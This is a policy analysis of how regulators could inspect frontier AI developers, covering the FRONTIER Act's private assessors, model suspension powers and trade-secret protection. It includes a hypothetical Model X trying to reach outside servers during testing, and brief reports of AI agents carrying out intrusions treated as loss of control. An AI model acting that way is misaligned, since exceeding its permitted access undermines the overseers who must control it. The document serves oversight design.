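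| The last 50 changes to the training code | Review records for each change | Model X wrote 41; staff spent a median of four minutes reviewing them |
| Everyone who can copy the model's weights | The company's published security framework | 37 people have permission; the framework says "a small number" |
| An attempt to copy a large dummy file out of the weight store | The company's description of its alarms | The alarm sounded after six minutes; nobody responded for 25 |

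The inspectors spend most of the afternoon on the alert from day 41, which the on-call engineer had closed after 20 minutes as expected test behaviour. One inspector asks her a question that Bennett gives as an example from bank supervision: "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" She says the test involved hacking tasks, so network activity seemed normal. The inspectors open the test's configuration, which shows that the model should have had no access to outside servers. They record her explanation next to the configuration and request the model's full transcript.

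The 50 code changes are the most direct evidence of whether Model X can automate AI research. Four minutes per review might mean that the changes were trivial or that staff had stopped checking carefully. The inspectors copy ten randomly chosen changes for outside experts to judge.

Before leaving, the inspectors write down every request, who answered it and the fingerprint of every file they copied. They also note that Company A's lawyers withheld a memo about Model X as privileged. Company A gets a copy of this record and has three days to add corrections, which appear next to the original entries.

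The inspectors saw only Company A's own data centre. If Company A's engineers were also running a version of Model X on servers rented from a cloud company, those servers wouldn't appear on the scheduler, and the warrant wouldn't let the inspectors into the cloud company's buildings. The inspectors would have to ask for Company A's cloud contracts and bills to find that version.

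## Access through licensed private auditors

The inspectors in that example worked for the government. A law can instead make Company A open its records and systems to a private assessor, who reports to a public agency. The government then needs fewer specialists of its own, but it learns about Model X second-hand.

The fullest American plan of this kind is the *FRONTIER Act*, a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write most of the detailed rules. It would also let the Commerce Secretary order a company to stop using a model, even internally.

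### Which companies have to let an assessor in

The bill covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP and adds duties as the companies grow. A company must meet both financial thresholds to enter a higher tier.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | A public report on each new model at release; serious incidents reported within 72 hours |
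| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published safety framework, a yearly outside audit, registration, and periodic summaries of the risks of internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses for the purpose |

Company A earns $5 billion in about five weeks, but it is less clear whether it meets the spending test. Running 100,000 accelerators for three years at $2 an hour each costs about $5.3 billion, and some of them serve customers. Salaries, data and rented computing would probably bring Company A's spending above $10 billion. If so, it would need both the yearly audit and an IVO, because the duties are cumulative.

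Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but objects to requiring both tests. A research company could spend far more than $10 billion before earning anything, and it would escape the IVO and, with less than $50 million in revenue, the audit too. King would let either test place a company in the top tier. He also wants the Under Secretary to be able to lower the computation threshold, since the bill only allows raising it.

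### What the auditor and the IVO have to judge

The yearly auditor checks whether a company followed its own published framework, while an IVO has to judge whether that framework and the company's monitoring and safeguards are good enough. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill uses the same harm threshold for catastrophic risk as California's SB 53 (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage), and the incident must involve help with weapons, an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control.

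Neither assessor has to decide whether Model X can automate AI research. The framework must name the capability thresholds that the company uses to identify catastrophic risk and explain how test results affect the decision to use a model internally. The IVO would examine the evidence on automated research if Company A listed it as a threshold. If Company A left it out, the IVO could call the framework inadequate, but the bill doesn't require it to.

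To get a licence, an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, if its methods become obsolete, or if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards. The last ground does not apply if the IVO shows that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

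### What the assessor can see

A very large developer must give its IVO timely access on request to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and to any other information reasonably necessary for the assessment. The duty covers internal use and applies year-round. An IVO already working at Company A could therefore ask about Model X on day 0, long before the government testers in most of the Senate and House bills would see it. It could also ask for a list of every checkpoint, which those testers might not get.

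The clause on IVO access doesn't mention model weights, fine-tuning or versions without safeguards. Access to "systems" probably includes running Model X, but Company A could argue that fine-tuning it isn't reasonably necessary for judging the company's safety practices. The Under Secretary could settle this in the minimum requirements for assessments.

The company may also impose security rules on its assessors, and the bill gives it more freedom with the yearly auditor than with the IVO.

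| | Yearly auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted restrictions | Limits on note-taking, copying, keeping or removing material; review on the company's premises; confidentiality | "Reasonable" security and confidentiality rules, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
| Payment | May not depend on the result | Left to the Under Secretary's conflict-of-interest rules |
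| Record of limits | Must describe the information reviewed | Must describe any material limit on scope, access or information |

Some restrictions that seem harmless determine what an assessor can find. Model X's copies could write trillions of tokens in four months, so an assessor who is only allowed to read transcripts on a company screen will see almost none of them. To search them, she needs either a copy of the transcripts or a search tool that she controls on the company's machines.

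The duty to record limits is useful because the Under Secretary would at least know that an assessment was incomplete. But the IVO decides which limits are material, and it can't record that a model was left out if nobody told it the model existed.

If Company A turns an IVO away, the IVO cannot compel access. It can refer the violation to the Attorney General, but it would be reporting the client that chose it. The Attorney General can sue for an injunction and a fine of up to $1 million a day, or about 0.7% of Company A's daily revenue.

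### What reaches the government

At least every six months, an IVO must send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore can't hold back an unfavorable report, though the bill doesn't bar it from commenting on drafts.

The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond to the recommendations, and the IVO has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. The Under Secretary gets the result within 30 days of the original report. The bill itself does not require the developer to carry out the recommendations, but the Under Secretary may write rules that do. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill but asked for more government tools to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

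An IVO must report sooner in two cases. If it concludes that an earlier finding no longer holds, for example because the model has developed new capabilities, it must send a supplemental report within seven days. If it finds that inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Under Secretary can also order an ad hoc assessment at any time to check earlier findings, see whether fixes worked or respond to a significant change in risk. This is the closest the bill comes to letting Commerce send its own investigators. The bill sets no deadline for these assessments and doesn't say who picks the IVO, so Company A might be able to choose the same assessor whose work Commerce doubted.

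The developer and the IVO must also give the Under Secretary and the Attorney General the unredacted report and its supporting materials on request, and must keep those materials for five years. Commerce could read Model X's logs if the IVO had copied them. If Company A's security rules had prevented copying, the parties could dispute whether the logs count as supporting materials.

Violating that duty also carries no fine. The list of subsections that carry fines of up to $1 million a day omits it but includes one that places no duty on developers, so the omission may be a drafting error. The Attorney General could still ask a judge for an injunction.

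The text contradicts itself on whether officials can see the full yearly audit report. One clause gives them only the redacted report, even on request. Another requires a developer that redacts a publication under the same section to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. An agency would want Congress to resolve this conflict before it needed the redacted material.

The public gets a redacted version of each IVO report within 30 days. The developer may remove only what is reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its risk-prevention methods, public safety, national security or personal privacy, and it must describe and justify each removal. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has signed up to receive the reports, can challenge a redaction as too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to rule.

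### Suspending a model under section 8

Section 8 lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It applies to every frontier developer, including those too small for an IVO. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement.

An order against Model X would go through these steps:

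1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. Company A gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time.
2. Company A has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show the company all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it.
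3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
4. While it is still in force, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which needs a written finding with its factual basis. If the department has published relevant test methods, it must apply them first.
5. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on fresh findings.

If Company A asked for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30 days, the Secretary would have only from day 40 to day 45 to issue the final order. Afterwards, the Secretary could not issue another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts were materially different.

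Courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A federal court in Washington can review a final order, but only for arbitrariness or legal error, and the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The fine for breaking an order is up to $10 million a day, about 7% of Company A's daily revenue, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to 10 years.

An order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and, unless the order provides otherwise, any later model trained in substantial part on the model's outputs. So Company A couldn't get around a suspension by distilling Model X into a student model. California's computation count has a gap for distillation.

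It is unclear how close a disaster must be for the risk to count as "imminent." The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material *risk* of disaster. Under a literal reading, a model that already poses such a risk qualifies even if the disaster might be years away. A judge might well decide that "imminent" requires more. Either way, proof that Model X can automate AI research would not be enough. The Secretary would have to connect that ability to something like an escape from Company A's control.

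Section 8 would also become the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic, but it may not fully prevent similar letters, because an official could justify one on other grounds, such as foreign access to American technology.

### What evidence an order would rest on

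The bill as introduced gives the Commerce Department no power to subpoena or inspect. For a very large developer, the Secretary would rely on the IVO's reports and supporting materials, ad hoc assessments, and the company's own incident reports and summaries of internal risk. Officials could also use intelligence or results from voluntary tests, or try to use a power from another law, such as section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

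The bill would require companies to report more kinds of incidents than California does. It counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical incident, even if nobody is hurt, and the 72-hour deadline runs from when the company has facts supporting a reasonable belief that one occurred. The two intrusions by OpenAI's agents would probably qualify, though the bill doesn't define loss of control. But the 72 hours would not have started during the weeks when OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done.

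An engineer at the company might be a better source. The Under Secretary must set up a confidential way for any member of the public to report a critical incident, and an employee could use it without going through the company or the IVO. But the Under Secretary is required to review only the reports from developers.

Much less evidence is available on smaller developers. King's research company that spends billions and has no revenue could receive a section 8 order, but no outside assessor would have examined it. The Secretary would have to rely on the company's own reports or a leak.

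At the hearing, this favours a company that has withheld information. Suppose the Secretary suspends Model X because an IVO found that the model had tried to reach outside servers, and Company A replies that the attempts were part of a test. The test configuration would settle the question. If the IVO never obtained it, the Secretary has 45 days to get it through an ad hoc assessment. If that fails, the Secretary must carry the burden of proof without it. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that allows the Under Secretary to demand documents and testimony for any matter under the Act. The *Morton Salt* line of cases would support such a power.

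### Revisions and rival bills

The bill was still in committee in late November. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing that month and thought Congress might vote on a combined AI package in December.

On 19 November, Trahan published a section-by-section outline of a revised version. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the revised version would let more protective state laws stand, and that its full text had not appeared. Reports on the outline focus on this change and give no sign that Commerce would gain subpoena power.

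A rival House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown directly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face intrusion, which prompted the bill, involved an unreleased model in a test. The bill would not cover Model X during any of its four months of internal use.

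Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report of 16 October. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would require private evaluators to register with Commerce and assess developers periodically, let developers pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, and give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

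The main difference is who can suspend a model. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the suspension, and no other federal department or official could order one. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that rule, having lost access to its own models for weeks after a letter from Lutnick. The rule would also protect other developers from politically motivated orders. But it would delay suspensions, and Commerce would need to persuade a judge at the start, with evidence it would still have to get from the evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

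In its 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Because certification was voluntary, it might have attracted companies that had good practices and feared lawsuits, but a company hiding a dangerous model could have declined it.

California's AB 1405, also from 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct by auditors, but it would not have required developers to hire one. Illinois's SB 315 seems closer to the FRONTIER Act's middle tier because it relies on outside audits of developers.

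Saxena reports that Trahan's office said the introduced federal bill would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. King instead describes the bill as overriding *new* state laws. AB 1405 might survive on either reading, because its duties fall on auditors and the federal clause protects developers.

### The case for private assessors

Private assessors could solve part of the staffing problem that makes government testing difficult, because they can pay more than a federal agency and hire faster. King expects former engineers from AI companies, insurance specialists and people from government AI institutes to found IVOs. He traces the idea of IVOs to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete over how to meet them.

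An IVO is also attractive because it could replace a benchmark as soon as the models outgrew it. Its staff also don't answer to the President, which matters to developers because of what happened in the summer of 2026.

This arrangement is less insulated from politics than it looks, though. The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, who grants and revokes the licences, and the bill doesn't require Senate confirmation. An administration that disliked a company could pressure its IVO. The bill also authorizes no money for the office apart from registration fees, which cover only the cost of registration, and a small office would have trouble reading supporting materials.

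Competition between assessors could also make their assessments less accurate. King argues that no developer wants a slow, incompetent or expensive IVO. But a developer might also prefer one that asks fewer questions.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how strong that pull can be. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reported that the auditors found 7% of plants above the legal limit for particles, while independent measurements showed 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant,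 and the plants cut their pollution.

The FRONTIER Act lets developers choose their IVO. The bill's strongest counterweight is the threat of losing a licence, since IVOs are immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except for wilful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone. But an IVO loses its licence only after a failure comes to light. Random assignment and payment from a central fund would fit easily into the bill, and the Under Secretary could use ad hoc assessments to repeat a sample of the IVOs' work, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

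IVOs could produce a higher or lower share of bad reports than pollution auditors, because the safety of an AI model is much harder to measure than pollution. An assessor who accepts a weak safety test may honestly believe the result, whereas a false chimney reading is plainly false.

There may also be too few qualified assessors. Suppose six very large developers each need two reports a year, and each report takes six people 11 weeks, the length of METR's study of Anthropic. The reports would then take 792 person-weeks a year, or about 17 people working full time. That is a small number, but these people must understand frontier models, have no disqualifying ties to the industry and be willing to work for an organization whose clients could pay them far more. Accenture, which runs a joint business with Anthropic, might fail the independence test.

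The bill requires a very large developer to hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take clients. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and the licensing rules took the full 180 days, the deadline would fall in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. If no organisation qualified, the requirement would never take effect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

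### One alert on its way to the Secretary

The government inspectors in the earlier example found an alert from day 41, when Model X tried to contact an outside server. Under the FRONTIER Act, the record of that attempt would go through several parties before it reached the Commerce Secretary.

| Who has the fact | How it could be lost | What in the bill could save it |
|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | She closes the alert after 20 minutes as normal for a hacking test, so nobody files an incident report | The IVO can ask for closed alerts as well as confirmed incidents |
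| IVO assessor | She sees it among 600 others on a screen she can't copy from, and doesn't open the test's configuration | She can ask for the configuration and interview the engineer |
| IVO's lead partner | He condenses it to "network controls need improvement" | He must certify that the report omits nothing material, and the IVO could lose its licence if the weakness later proves serious |
| Under Secretary's staff | They read a short finding in a long report and request nothing further | They can demand the supporting materials or order an ad hoc assessment |
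| Commerce Secretary | The memo covers six companies and mentions Model X in a sentence | An order needs a written factual basis, which should send somebody back to the log |

The fact has to pass through four handovers to reach the Secretary. If each handover independently preserved it 80% of the time, the Secretary would hear of it in about 41% of cases, or about 66% if each preserved it 90% of the time. Nobody has measured the real rates, and the handovers aren't independent, since an assessor who sees the danger clearly will probably make it clear to her partner too.

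The licence rule may make the middle of the chain worse. If an IVO can protect itself by reporting a weakness, it has a reason to report every weakness it finds, and the attempt on day 41 could then reach the Under Secretary as item 83 on a list of 140.

When the government learns of an alert also depends on the assessor's judgement. Suppose the IVO reported on day 30 and its next report is due six months later, around day 210. If the assessor thinks the alert is minor, the government reads about it in that report, three months after Model X's launch. If she investigates and the IVO decides on day 60 that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary must be told by day 63 and could suspend internal use the same day.

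An Under Secretary with a small staff could review some of the evidence directly by asking for the original material behind ten randomly chosen findings in each report, along with ten closed alerts that the IVO had judged unimportant. Twelve reports a year would produce 240 files, which two or three specialists could read properly.

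## Protecting trade secrets given to a regulator

When an inspector, tester or assessor copies files at Company A, the company can lose control of some of its most valuable knowledge. Strong legal protection for that knowledge removes one of Company A's best reasons for resisting a regulator's demand. But if the protection goes too far, nobody outside the agency can check whether a finding about Model X is right.

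### Which information is a trade secret

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, and if it has economic value because competitors don't know it and can't readily work it out. Four kinds of information about Model X would probably qualify:

- Training methods, such as the settings for each stage, the practice tasks, and tricks that save computation.
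- The data mixture, meaning the sources, the proportions of code, mathematics and ordinary web text, and the rules for throwing out poor material.
- The architecture, meaning the size of the network and how its parts connect.
- Unreleased results, including failures. Model X's training run used 96 million accelerator-hours, which cost about $192 million at $2 an hour. A rival that learned why a similar run had failed could avoid paying for the same mistake.

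xAI, the developer of Grok, has made the case for data mixtures in court. Its training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", it argued in a complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

Embarrassing information is not necessarily a trade secret. Company A would like to keep the day-41 alert secret, but a competitor could hardly make money from knowing that Model X tried to contact an outside server. The transcript is harder to classify because it might also show the company's prompts and tools.

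A patent holder can sue anyone who copies the published invention, but the owner of a trade secret generally loses it for good once the information is public. Giving the information to an agency that must keep it confidential does not end the protection, but the agency could later release it by mistake. In 1982, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) mistakenly released the formula of Roundup, Monsanto's weedkiller, in answer to a freedom-of-information request. An agency could also use one company's elicitation methods to test a competitor's model, and its staff could leave to work for that competitor.

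### What American law protects, and from whom

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information that they learn through their work, unless another law authorizes the disclosure. Congress can pass such a law at any time. Violators can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year. The Act refers to a person "being" an officer or employee, so it's unclear whether it covers people who have left the government. It doesn't cover state officials in California or New York.

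Anyone can request records from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper had asked how much money individual shops received through food stamps. Lower courts had long required proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

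Company A could meet this test for Model X's evaluation scores without proving that a rival would profit from them. The Court left open whether the assurance of privacy is essential, so an agency should give one in writing with each demand. Since 2016, agencies can withhold a record only if they foresee harm from releasing it or another law forbids its release. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that under Exemption 4 this harm must be to the company's commercial or financial interests, which restores part of the harm requirement that *Argus Leader* removed.

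Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold records but does not require it to. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler sued to stop the government from releasing reports on its hiring of women and minorities. The Supreme Court held that neither FOIA nor the Trade Secrets Act gave the company a right to sue to block the release. But a company can ask a court to review the agency's decision under general administrative law, in what lawyers call a reverse-FOIA suit, and a release that violates the Trade Secrets Act would be unlawful. A 1987 executive order requires agencies to warn a company and consider its objections before releasing its information, which gives the company time to sue. Since a president can revoke an executive order, a law on AI developers should itself require this warning.

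None of these protections keeps the information from Congress. FOIA's exemptions are not grounds for withholding records from Congress, so a committee could ask the agency for the whole Model X file. A senator who read from it at a hearing would be immune from prosecution.

### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The leading case applying this rule to trade secrets is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it gave to the government when it applied to register pesticides. Congress later let the EPA publish much of this data and use it to judge competitors' applications. Monsanto argued that both the publication and the use were takings.

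The Court agreed that trade secrets are property. Whether the EPA had taken Monsanto's depended mainly on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data, which varied because the law had changed twice.

| Date of submission | What the law said then | Would later publication or use be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Pesticide law was silent; the Trade Secrets Act banned unauthorized disclosure | No, because nobody had promised Monsanto confidentiality |
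| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA could not publish data that it accepted as trade secrets, or use it for competitors without consent | Yes, if it broke that promise and Monsanto received too little compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could publish most safety data, and use data for competitors after a set period | No, because Monsanto knew the terms |

The promise matters because a trade secret's value lies in the owner's power to keep others from using it. A company that submits data under a guarantee of secrecy keeps that power, and the government takes it away by breaking the guarantee. But if the company knew when it submitted the data that the agency might publish it, it had already accepted that loss in return for a registration.

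Justice O'Connor disagreed about the earliest period. She thought the Trade Secrets Act had given Monsanto as firm an expectation of secrecy as any clause in the pesticide law could. She also distinguished publication from use inside the agency, because internal use might help American competitors but would not affect Monsanto's position in foreign markets.

Suppose Congress promised complete secrecy in 2027, the agency collected Model X's training methods in 2028, and Congress let the agency publish them in 2029. Publication would break the promise, and Company A could claim compensation. If losing its lead cost Company A 5% of a year's revenue, the claim would be worth $2.5 billion, or 25 times what the bipartisan House draft would authorize for CAISI each year. The first statute would be much safer if it listed what the agency may publish, which other bodies may see the rest, and whether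 testers may reuse a method on another company's model.

A takings claim would not stop publication, however. The Court held that a company can't get an injunction against a lawful federal taking if it can sue for compensation afterwards. To prevent the release, Company A would have to use the *Chrysler* route.

A disclosure rule can be a taking even when companies have advance notice of it. Massachusetts required cigarette makers to list the ingredients of each brand by weight, and allowed the state to publish the lists if this could reduce risks to public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston held that the law was a taking, although the judges in the majority did not agree on the reasons. The lead opinion distinguished *Monsanto* because the companies received no special benefit in return for their ingredient lists, only permission to keep selling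 a lawful product.

The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a requirement that growers hand over part of their raisin crop. "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack", the Court explained. A model that can attack computer networks looks more like a dangerous pesticide. But Company A needs no licence to use Model X internally, so it would get nothing in return for its secrets. Wills's proposal, under which only supervised companies could train the largest models, would strengthen the government's position.

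*Monsanto* and *Philip Morris* both concerned the publication of trade secrets or their use for someone else's benefit. Neither court held that an agency takes a trade secret merely by reading it in confidence, and a determining body need do no more than that with most of what it collects about Model X.

### xAI's challenge to California

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The summary covers 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, whether they contain copyrighted material, and when the developer collected them. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes that developers must publish the summary by the time they make a system publicly available, so the law would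 not apply to Model X while it is used only internally.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, claiming that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague. In early March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that xAI could sue, since the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, but he found the takings claim too abstract, according to PPC Land. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

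xAI's difficulty is that the published summaries contain so little. OpenAI's groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships and synthetic data. xAI has published one too. It argues that even a partial account could tip off rivals about which data to collect, while California's lawyers say that it has not identified a single trade secret it would have to reveal.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges seemed sceptical of the challenge and cited the court's recent rulings on drug prices and climate change. One of them, Danielle Forrest, though, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November. The law remains in force,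 and Judge Bernal has paused his own proceedings.

The appeal could still affect laws unrelated to training data. American courts apply different levels of scrutiny to laws that compel speech. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling government interest and a rule closely fitted to it, and few laws survive it. Judge Bernal applied the intermediate level often used for commercial speech. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985) and covers factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a product. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if xAI succeeds in narrowing *Zauderer*, it would call the transparency rules in SB 53 and the RAISE Act into question. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* considers the takings and vagueness arguments less of a threat to other AI laws.

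### Disclosure to an agency and disclosure to the public

Two Ninth Circuit rulings show how the constitutional objections change when information goes to an agency. The older is *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires drug companies to report and explain large price increases. The state publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. The court upheld the reporting rule under intermediate scrutiny. It also rejected the industry's claim that publishing a trade secret under the public-interest exception would always be an unconstitutional taking. Judge Bea, who would have struck down part of the reporting rule, agreed on the takings claim because Oregon's trade secret law had long contained such an exception. Here too, the outcome depended on what the companies had reason to expect.

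According to Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you*, the decision means that the Ninth Circuit applies strict scrutiny to government reporting requirements only if they demand a political or ideological statement. In an earlier case, the court ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation.

In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit similarly divided California's climate disclosure laws. Legal 500's *California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that the state may require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. The court found that the rules on emissions elsewhere in the supply chain, and on climate-related financial risk, were likely unconstitutional. A developer could argue that the published risk frameworks in SB 53 resemble the climate risk reports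 the court objected to.

Under the First Amendment, a determining body's safest demands are for records and numbers, such as Model X's training computation, test transcripts and access logs. Requiring Company A to say whether it considers Model X superintelligent, and why, comes closer to compelling an opinion, particularly if the agency publishes the answer. Confidential delivery doesn't entirely remove the First Amendment question. Judge Bea argued in his partial dissent that courts should look at the content of compelled speech, whatever its format.

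The drug companies have asked the Supreme Court to review the Oregon decision, and xAI filed its own brief in March (Supreme Court docket, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day*, 2026). In June the justices asked the federal government for its opinion (Scherer, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*, 2026). One of the questions is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect the government to keep their trade secrets (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*, 2026).

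Congress faces a trade-off in writing detailed licensing and inspection rules for AI developers. The rules would help the government defend warrantless inspections. But if the Supreme Court accepted that highly regulated companies cannot reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay confidential, the same rules could also deny developers compensation when an agency published their methods. Developers would then have even more reason to fight the rules.

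### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

The EU's main confidentiality rule is Article 78 of the AI Act. It binds the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act, which should include the outside experts who test models for the AI Office. They must protect trade secrets and source code, as well as the effectiveness of inspections and investigations.

Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess risk and exercise their powers. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it when they no longer need it. Article 78 also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators in other countries under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

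Company A could use the words "strictly necessary" to resist a demand for Model X's training methods. The Commission would have a good answer if Model X had invented one of those methods, because the method would then be evidence of what the model can do. The deletion rule could also make it harder for Company A or an outside researcher to challenge a finding if the Commission had already destroyed the evidence for it.

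The EU's treaties oblige officials to keep professional secrets even after they leave, which avoids the doubt about whether the American Trade Secrets Act covers former officials. But Article 78 does not fully guarantee confidentiality, because the EU's general law on access to documents requires institutions to release commercially sensitive documents if there is an overriding public interest. In *PTC Therapeutics* (2020), the EU's highest court upheld the release of a drug maker's clinical study report and refused to presume that disclosure would harm the company. It has not yet applied that approach to documents about AI models.

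### Safeguards during a review

The most reliable way to keep a secret out of an agency's files is for inspectors to read it without copying it. American patent courts often use this method for source code. The opposing side's experts read the code on a computer with no internet connection and can print only a limited number of pages. Inspectors could read Model X's training code the same way at Company A. FOIA covers only records that an agency has created or obtained, so nobody could use it to request code that stayed at Company A, although the inspectors' own notes would probably count as agency records.

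This works for a few thousand lines of code but not for Model X's transcripts, which inspectors would have to search with software. The agency also needs to preserve the evidence behind its findings. Company A could keep a sealed copy of each file the inspectors read, while the agency records the file's fingerprint. If a finding went to court, the judge could order Company A to produce the file, then check it against the fingerprint.

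Inspectors of chemical plants have long dealt with a similar conflict. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a member state can ask for a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state. The inspected state may use *managed access* to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers, or limiting sample analysis to checking whether certain chemicals are present. It can also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden does not violate the treaty.

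Managed access could work like this at Company A:

| Secret | What Company A hides | How inspectors could still check |
|---|---|---|
| A training method that Model X invented | The method, from everyone except one expert who reads it on site | They compare the cost of a small training run with and without it |
| The data mixture | File names and exact proportions | Software that both sides have examined searches the data for the agency's test questions and reports only the number of matches |
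| The architecture | The number and arrangement of the model's parameters | Chip logs show the total computation |
| Customers' conversations | All text | A filter removes them before the inspectors search the logs |

The chemical model has limits. By 2025 no state had requested a challenge inspection, so the evidence that managed access works there comes mainly from practice exercises. A chemical test can also give a yes-or-no answer, whereas judging whether Model X can automate AI research depends on details. If Company A let no inspector see the method Model X invented, the agency could measure how much computation the method saved and still not know whether the idea was original or came from a published paper.

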